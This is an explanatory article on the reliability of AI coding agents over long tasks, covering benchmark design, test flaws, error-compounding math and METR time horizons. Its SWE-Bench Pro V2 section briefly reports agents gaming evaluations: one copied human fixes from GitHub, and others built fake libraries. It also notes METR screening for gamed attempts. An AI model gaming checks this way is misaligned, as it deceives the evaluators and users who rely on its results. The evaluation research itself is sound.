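# How reliable AI coding agents are over long, multi-step work

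## What a coding agent does and how its success is scored

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it decides the work is done. A person describes the work in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent returns changed code. As of late 2026, the best agents complete nearly all of the single requests in the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that researchers most often use to compare them. But a software project is a long series of requests, each starting from the code the last one left, and an agent that handles one request well may still do badly over a series of fifty.

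### From issue to submitted change

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. Each recorded change is a commit. On GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, a user who runs into a bug or wants a feature writes an issue, a short description of the problem. Someone with a fix then opens a pull request, a proposal to add their commits to the project. The project's maintainers can discuss it, send it back, or accept it, which is called merging.

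Most projects also contain unit tests. A unit test is a small piece of code that runs another piece of code and checks the result, for instance that a function for adding numbers returns 5 when given 2 and 3. Programmers run the tests after each change, and if a test that used to pass now fails, they call it a regression.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds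 the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user.

This loop does not guarantee that the work is correct. The request ends when the model sends a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" in Bolin's example, whatever state the code is in. The prompt also grows with every action, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a condensed version, so on long tasks the model relies partly on a summary of what it did earlier.

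*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) follows two agents as they try to fix the same bug in the web framework Django. The function floatformat, which formats numbers for display, was losing digits from high-precision decimals. The correct fix is one line long. Both agents used the same harness with different models. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted a working change after 37 actions. The agent running the older GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors (mistakes that stop code from running), never ran the project's tests, and failed after 36 actions.

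Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same contrast across the 9,374 runs in their data, from 19 agents on 500 tasks. Agents that read more before editing and used a larger share of their actions for checking succeeded more often. Easy tasks cannot explain the difference, because the study compared different agents on the same task. But better models might explain it, since they may both succeed more often and tend to have these habits.

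### How SWE-bench grades a change

To measure how often agents succeed, researchers need many tasks with known right answers. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular open-source Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In an average task, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix adds or removes 33 lines.

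The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the human fix, but not the fix or the tests that came with it. Once the agent submits, the grading program applies its change to the code and runs two sets of tests, which researchers call hidden tests. Tests in the first set failed on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the agent solved the reported problem. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches regressions; the median task has 51 of these. A single failure in either set fails the whole task, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. The agent can run the tests already in the repository and write its own, but it doesn't see the grading results before it submits.

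After grading, the agent's code goes no further. The next task starts from another version that people wrote.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and published the 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard measure of coding ability. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and nearly half of all the tasks come from Django.

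### Faulty tests and vague descriptions

Developers write a pull request's tests to confirm their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. For example, the tests for one task from the Python code checker pylint import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in the mathematics library sympy. The task description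 covers only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three.

The auditors chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the full benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to judge all 500 tasks. The judges read each task's description and tests and assessed whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both judges flagged 23% of the tasks. The thirty best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. That gap does not prove that the failed changes were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed changes, of which 61% passed. Looser tests may also pass incorrect changes. When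 they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes on those tasks passed. The 61% therefore probably overstates the share of correct solutions, but looseness alone does not easily explain the difference between the two figures.

Unfair tests can also mislead research into why agents fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção list twelve tasks with very short fixes that none of their 19 agents solved, and they blame gaps in architectural reasoning and domain knowledge. Two of those twelve are the tasks Aggarwal and Hu use to illustrate overly strict tests. In one, Django crashed when someone submitted a date with an enormous year, month or day. The issue reports only the crash, but the hidden test passes only if the function returns the exact text "0-0-0". An agent that stopped the crash by returning the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid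 dates, would fail the test.

Tests can also accept incorrect changes. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes that the original tests had accepted from thirty leading submissions.

Models can also memorize the answers, because the issues and fixes are public and models train on public code. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of Verified tasks, in some cases the human fix itself, from a short hint or just the task's identifier. Memorizing a fix helps most where the tests are unfair, because the model then already has the function name or return value that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose 731 public tasks involve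 larger changes and include additional written requirements.

The recommendation lasted until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Besides the faults already seen in Verified, the reviewers found descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour and tests that didn't check part of the requested feature.

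### Where single-task scores stand

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It received a selection of files and had to write its change without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results table dated 1 September from the outside evaluator Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 97.0% on the screened set. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

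A score of 97% is hard to reconcile with the audits. If 16% of the tasks have tests that can reject correct work, an agent that knew only the issue and the code should score well below 97%. Some agents probably guess the conventions that the tests depend on, and some have probably seen the answers.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. When a description left out something the tests depended on, they added it, then required a second engineer who had never seen the original to solve the task from the new description alone. When the tests were at fault, they almost always discarded the task. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. Flaws in the benchmark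 had clearly caused many of the earlier failures. No agent had solved 18 of the tasks before the descriptions were corrected, and all of the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

Dan and colleagues also had to keep agents from passing tasks without doing the work. Before the repairs, one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site. Some agents that could not download a software library made a fake one. The researchers now cut off the internet during the work and grade each change in a fresh copy of the project, so anything the agent altered outside its submitted change has no effect. They cannot rule out that models remember the fixes from training, since the fixes are older than the models.

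Performance on unfamiliar code may be much lower, though the evidence is limited. Specific Labs, a startup, tested agents on private codebases licensed from companies (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, compared with 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The test had only ten tasks, involving work such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. These tasks differ from most open-source bug fixes, so the drop may have causes other than the code being private.

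### What a single-task score leaves out

Every SWE-bench task starts from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. A clumsy change that passes the hidden tests scores the same as an elegant one, and no later task depends on either. In a real project, later requests build on earlier changes. Measuring how well an agent works on top of its own code requires a benchmark that chains requests together.

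The score also does not show how consistent an agent is. The usual figure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Suppose agent A always solves the same nine tasks out of ten, while agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both score 90%. But if each makes five attempts at every task, agent A succeeds all five times on 90% of them and agent B on only 59%. Researchers call this stricter measure pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Results from Dan and colleagues hint at how much consistency might matter. They ran three models once on every task in each of three harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The remaining 65% or so combines luck with weaknesses specific to individual models, and a single attempt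 in each setting is not enough to separate them.

Passing tests also doesn't mean that anyone would use the code. The evaluation group METR has asked project maintainers directly whether they would. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two solve rates on a harder benchmark, a basic rate and one that also considers design and taste. Claude Fable 5's rate drops from 46.5% to 29.1% when design and taste are included. Of the four models compared, GPT-5.5 has the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but the lowest rate with design and taste included, 15.9%.

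## How failures multiply over a series of steps

A step, in the calculations that follow, is anything that either succeeds or fails: a word in an answer, a command, or a whole request. Suppose an agent completes every step with the same probability p. Suppose also that the result of one step has no effect on the others, and that a single failure ruins the series. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a series of n steps with probability

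P = p^n

At p = 0.95, a series of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time.

The formula also works in reverse, to find how long a series the agent completes half the time. Setting P to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives the length that the agent completes nine times out of ten.

| Success per step (p) | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 90% of the time |
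|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Small gains in the per-step success rate, p, add the most steps when p is already high. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a fifth of a step to n, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without a failure, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35 steps. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to p and makes n ten times as large. When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles n.

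By the same formula, an agent needs a 98.6% chance of completing each request to have a 50% chance of getting through a software project of fifty requests without a failure.

### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, popularized this formula as an argument that language models are a dead end. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun used e for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with p = 1 − e. LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun had already presented the argument at a debate in March 2023 and, according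 to the marketing news site PPC Land, repeated it at a seminar in September 2025.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if one wrong token ruins an answer, half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and within about 700 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 tries. But a coding agent that works through hundreds of actions easily writes that much, and the best agents solve nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified. So either the error rate is around one in 300,000 tokens, or many wrong tokens do no lasting harm.

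Wrong tokens often do no lasting harm, because models correct them later. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then replace it. The chance of ending up with a correct answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

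Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing can undo an error. The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether real systems satisfy these assumptions. This is especially doubtful for coding agents, because they can run their code, see an error message and try again.

### Whether accuracy stays constant during a run

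*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.995 and then to 0.9975, the second gain is half the size of the first, but each gain roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at the same overall success rate. Progress on a benchmark of short tasks could therefore level off while the length of work that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

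They then tested whether p, the chance of getting a step right, stays constant. They gave language models a list of five-letter words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. With a constant p of 0.99, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

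Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled when they had to do both while keeping track of the total. A model's success rate on isolated steps can therefore be higher than its success rate on steps in a series.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the conversation showed only correct totals, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more often a model got its next turn wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model had correctly added the new number to the previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward did not itself count as an error. They call the effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes the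 most likely continuation is another mistake. Making models larger did not remove the effect.

Training models to reason before answering stopped earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely, at least in the Qwen3 models tested. With reasoning switched on, these models were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Reasoning also made long runs possible within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If each addition has the same, independent chance of success, those lengths correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per number. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would then make one model's run five times as long as the other's.

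Today's leading coding agents use models that reason in this way, so wrong answers in the conversation may harm their performance less. But a coding agent's mistakes also remain in the code, where they affect later work even in a new conversation.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, makes the strongest claim for the simple formula. Mittal ran nine models on four artificial tasks and compared three shapes for the decline in success: the geometric curve p^n, a straight line and a sudden drop. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But it fitted badly on the task that most resembles agent work, in which the model follows a hidden trail by calling a tool at each stop. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-stop trails. If p were constant, a sixteen-stop trail would be equivalent to two eight-stop trails in a row, so the model should have completed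 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%, of them. It completed 13%. DeepSeek-V3 completed 67% of the eight-stop trails and 27% of the sixteen-stop trails, compared with a predicted 45%. The reported rates on this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as Qwen2.5-72B's.

Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising failure rate. But the share could fall even if p is constant, because if runs never recover from an error, more of them will be off course at each later step. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each turn from the state the model had reached.

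The two studies also found opposite effects from shortening the models' history. Sinha and colleagues improved results by deleting older turns, whereas Mittal's models deteriorated faster when their history was shortened. In Sinha's running-total task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so deleting the rest only removes old mistakes. Mittal suggests that the models in his study lost reasoning they still needed. A coding agent whose harness replaces its history with a summary could lose both old mistakes and reasoning it still needs.

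Mittal's models, which include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are too old and small for their success rates to be good evidence about agents in late 2026. Mittal's projections are also wrong as stated. From an average success rate of 61% per step, Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred, but 0.61^8 is 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. A curve that declines as slowly as Mittal's could come from averaging over models and tasks with very different success rates per step.

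### When some chains are harder than others

Suppose half of all chains are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and the other half are harder, with a 90% chance of success at each step. The average success rate per step is still 95%. Over 20 steps, the easy chains always succeed and the harder ones succeed 12% of the time, so 56% of all chains succeed. Putting the 95% average into the formula predicts only 36%. Over 50 steps, 50% of chains succeed, while the formula predicts 8%. When chains differ in difficulty like this, using the average in the formula underestimates how often long chains succeed.

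The mixture also makes the failure rate among unbroken chains decline over time, because the harder chains fail early and the ones that remain are mostly easy. In this example, the rate drops from 5% at the start to about 1% after 20 steps, even though the agent has not improved.

Differences between steps within a chain have the opposite effect. If every chain contains 19 steps that always succeed and one that never does, the average success rate per step is again 0.95, but no chain succeeds.

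Real chains of programming requests differ greatly in difficulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of open-source projects. On their first attempts, the models each completed between 38% and 67% of the chains. If their results were independent of each other, the expected number of chains completed by all ten models would be about 0.3, and the expected number failed by all ten would be about 0.2. But all ten completed 16% of the chains, about 45 of them, and all ten failed another 16%.

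Cuadron and Gupta trace the difficulty to particular requests. Stronger models get past more of these requests, but the ones they still fail also stop weaker models. Some requests may be unfair, because language models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests and no person has reviewed them yet, though models from three families had to approve each one. If the descriptions have gaps like those in SWE-bench, most agents would fail at the same point.

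Even so, p^n comes close to one of the measured results. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, and 0.95^20 is 36%. In just under 40% of attempts, they finished a chain without failing any request or breaking any earlier test.

The formula p^n can give roughly the right share of completed chains even when agents don't fail at random. If 5% of requests are impossible for every agent, the rest are trivial, and the impossible ones are scattered at random, then about 36% of 20-request chains contain no impossible requests, which matches p^n. But every agent completes the same chains, and a second attempt at a failed chain stops at the same request. A 5% failure rate per request therefore doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same requests.

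### When one failure leads to another

The formula also assumes that an agent never recovers from a failure, but agents in BOBA-Bench sometimes did. They ended 51% of chains with every hidden test passing, about 12 percentage points more than the share they completed without any failure along the way. But each model repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests it failed.

To account for recovery, Miranda proposes treating the system as either on track or off track, with some chance of switching at each step. In *Multi-Step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) report the numbers needed for such a calculation. They tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 requests, with each request large enough to justify hours of work. Agents passed 70.2% of the requests that came right after a pass, but only 14.1% of those that came right after a failure.

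Let r be the share of requests that agents pass in the long run. Some of these passes follow another pass, which contributes 0.702 × r. Others follow a failure, which contributes 0.141 × (1 − r). In the long run these must add up to r itself:

r = 0.702r + 0.141(1 − r)

Solving this gives r = 0.141 / 0.439, or about 32%. So an agent's chance of passing a request has levelled off at about 32% by the fiftieth, rather than falling towards zero as p^n would suggest. The chance of passing all fifty still falls towards zero, because a single failure rules it out.

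The median chain in the benchmark has eight requests. Agents passed about 41% of requests in the first fifth of a chain, which is close enough to their pass rate on the first request. From that starting rate, they should pass 37% of second requests, 35% of third requests and 32% of eighth requests. The chance of passing all eight is 0.41 × 0.702^7, or about 3%, where 0.702 is the chance of passing a request after passing the previous one. Averaged over the nine models, agents actually solved 8.7% of the chains.

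The two-state estimate is much closer to the actual rate than the simple formula's. Agents passed about 35% of all requests, so the simple formula gives 0.35^8, or 0.02%. But the two-state estimate is still less than half the actual rate, and a better starting rate can't fix that. Even if agents always passed the first request, the estimate would be only 8.4%.

Differences in chain length explain a little of the gap. The calculation gives 10% for a chain of five requests and 0.3% for a chain of fifteen, so short chains raise the average. But at least half of the chains have eight or more requests, so the calculated average would stay below 7% even if all the others had only five.

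Most of the rest probably comes from pooling different models and kinds of work. The 70.2% combines nine models, which pass between 14% and 57% of their requests, and four kinds of work, with solve rates from 3% to 15%. A run that has passed every request so far is more likely to involve a strong model and an easy chain than one selected only for passing its latest request. Consistent with this explanation, the share of runs that have passed every request falls from 34.9% in the first fifth of a chain to 9.0% in the last fifth. For a chain of eight requests, that decline implies roughly 80% success on each further request, rather than 70%.

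Pooling could account for most of the gap between 70.2% and 14.1%, without any failure causing another. In an invented example, 36% of runs pass each request with probability 83%, the other 64% pass each request with probability 8%, and no request affects any other. The table compares this mixture with the other calculations. The calculated figures are for chains of eight requests, while the observed figures are for chains of all lengths.

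| | Observed | Independent requests | Two-state calculation | Invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate after a pass | 70.2% | 35% | 70.2% | 72% |
| Pass rate after a failure | 14.1% | 35% | 14.1% | 15% |
| Pass rate, start to end of chain | 41% to 28% | 35% throughout | 41% to 32% | 35% throughout |
| Chains solved | 8.7% | 0.02% | 3% | 8% |

The mixture comes close to the observed solve rate and both conditional pass rates, but it cannot explain why agents do worse towards the end of a chain. The two-state calculation predicts a decline, though a smaller one than Zeng and colleagues observed, so later requests may also be harder, or several failures may do more damage than one. Both are probably true, but Zeng and colleagues have not yet separated the two effects by giving agents the same later requests on correct code.

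Cuadron and Gupta did run such a comparison, and agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that contained one of their own earlier mistakes than on the developers' code. The harm must have come through the code, because each request in BOBA-Bench opens a new conversation. The agents therefore cannot have been imitating wrong answers they had just read, as the models did in the running-total experiment.

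### What repeated attempts show

Running an agent several times on the same work helps to separate bad luck from fixed weaknesses. Besides pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, researchers use a more lenient measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

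pass^k = p^k

If each attempt at a task independently has a 50% chance of success, an agent has a 94% chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 6% chance of solving it all four times (pass^4). If the agent instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both measures are 50%. The gap between them therefore shows how much the outcome varies from one attempt to the next.

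Coding agents fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 5.5 completes 66.7% of BOBA-Bench chains in a single attempt. If every attempt at every chain had that chance of success, the model would complete more than 99.9% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. Its actual pass@8 is 83.9%, so it failed 16% of the chains on all eight attempts. In Multi-Step SWE, the same model solves 18.5% of chains in a single attempt. If every attempt at every chain had that chance of success, four attempts would raise the share solved to 56%, but the actual pass@4 is 31.9%.

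Two agents with similar single-attempt scores can differ in how much they gain from trying again. On BOBA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra has a pass@1 of 53.2% and GLM-5.3-Flash has 51.1%. When each model gets eight attempts per chain, GPT-6 Astra completes 63.9% of the chains at least once and GLM-5.3-Flash completes 77.5%. On the chains that each model completed at least once, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash in 66%. So GLM-5.3-Flash can complete more chains, but GPT-6 Astra is more dependable on the ones it can complete. GLM-5.3-Flash's higher score over eight attempts only helps users who can tell which attempts worked.

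Results on single requests are even more lopsided. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 65% of its runs. If those runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about six tasks on all five attempts, but it solved 27. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of its runs. Under the same assumptions, it would have failed about three tasks on all five attempts, but it failed 19, submitting a change every time.

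On those 19 tasks, GPT-5's five wrong changes also resembled one another far more than changes to unrelated tasks do. Mehta concludes that the agent misreads the issue in the same way on each attempt. Changes to the same task would share some code anyway, but the repeated failures also support this conclusion. Agreement between several attempts is therefore weak evidence that the work is right. Sinha and colleagues found a similar result in the running-total task, where a majority vote over several answers at each turn improved accuracy only slightly.

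Faulty tests probably account for some of the repeated failures. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the Verified tasks. At 16%, a typical set of 50 would include eight faulty tasks. All four of Mehta's models failed the same eight of the 50 tasks on every attempt. The match may be a coincidence, but an agent that writes the same reasonable fix on all five attempts will fail an unfair test each time.

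*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found more variation between attempts on tasks outside programming. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. For each task, they took the share of successful attempts, s, and calculated (2s − 1)^2, which is 1 if all attempts end the same way and 0 if they split evenly between success and failure. An agent that succeeds on four of five attempts scores only 0.36.

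Consistency on this scale was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well an agent handles small changes to its instructions and tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over two years of new models, while accuracy rose much faster.

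However, their consistency score doesn't measure whether the work is correct. An agent that fails a task on all five attempts gets a perfect 1. By that measure, GPT-5 was perfectly consistent on the 19 tasks in Mehta's study that it never solved.

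## How success falls as tasks get longer

Real tasks rarely divide into equal, countable steps, so researchers need another way to measure their length. The evaluation group METR uses the time a skilled person takes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

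### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks in the version of the test that METR used until May 2026. Most are software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each one. Typically about four engineers attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times, or none, and relied on an expert's estimate.

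The models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate attempts per task, after which reviewers look for attempts that gamed the scoring. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of human time on one axis and the probability of success on the other. The curve is logistic, meaning that it has an S shape and that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor:

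p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, doubling the length halves the odds. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) explains in a technical note:

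horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, came very close to that, with 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. METR's figures for GPT-5, later that year, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the 50% horizon was about five and a half times the 80% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of about fourteen.

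The data give little support to the idea that newer models are getting better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can go down even though it does no worse on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that one value of β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate value for each, on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a single β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so much of the apparent widening of the gap between the two horizons may be noise.

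METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If 1% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would only reach 99%.

### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the times humans would take on them were more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

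METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and at that pace they would grow from one hour to 27 in about 17 months. When METR (2026) enlarged the earlier set of tasks in January, it calculated that horizons had doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025.

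On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but they did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

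A likely reason is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well when a program can check each answer within seconds. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

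### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its success rate on a one-hour or hundred-hour task still depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest shape, in which success falls exponentially with task length, just as p^n falls with the number of steps. This shape follows from a constant hazard rate, an idea Ord borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate here is the chance of failing in the next minute of task length, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25%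 chance of completing a two-day task.

If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord judged by eye that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. A constant hazard rate would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively, because halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. Ord suggested that if the model was right, tasks probably consist of many parts that must all go well, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

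People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. They also completed more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% expected from a constant hazard rate. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. The slower decline could also come from averaging over people of different abilities.

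In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with task length. For a 50% horizon of T, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T)^k)

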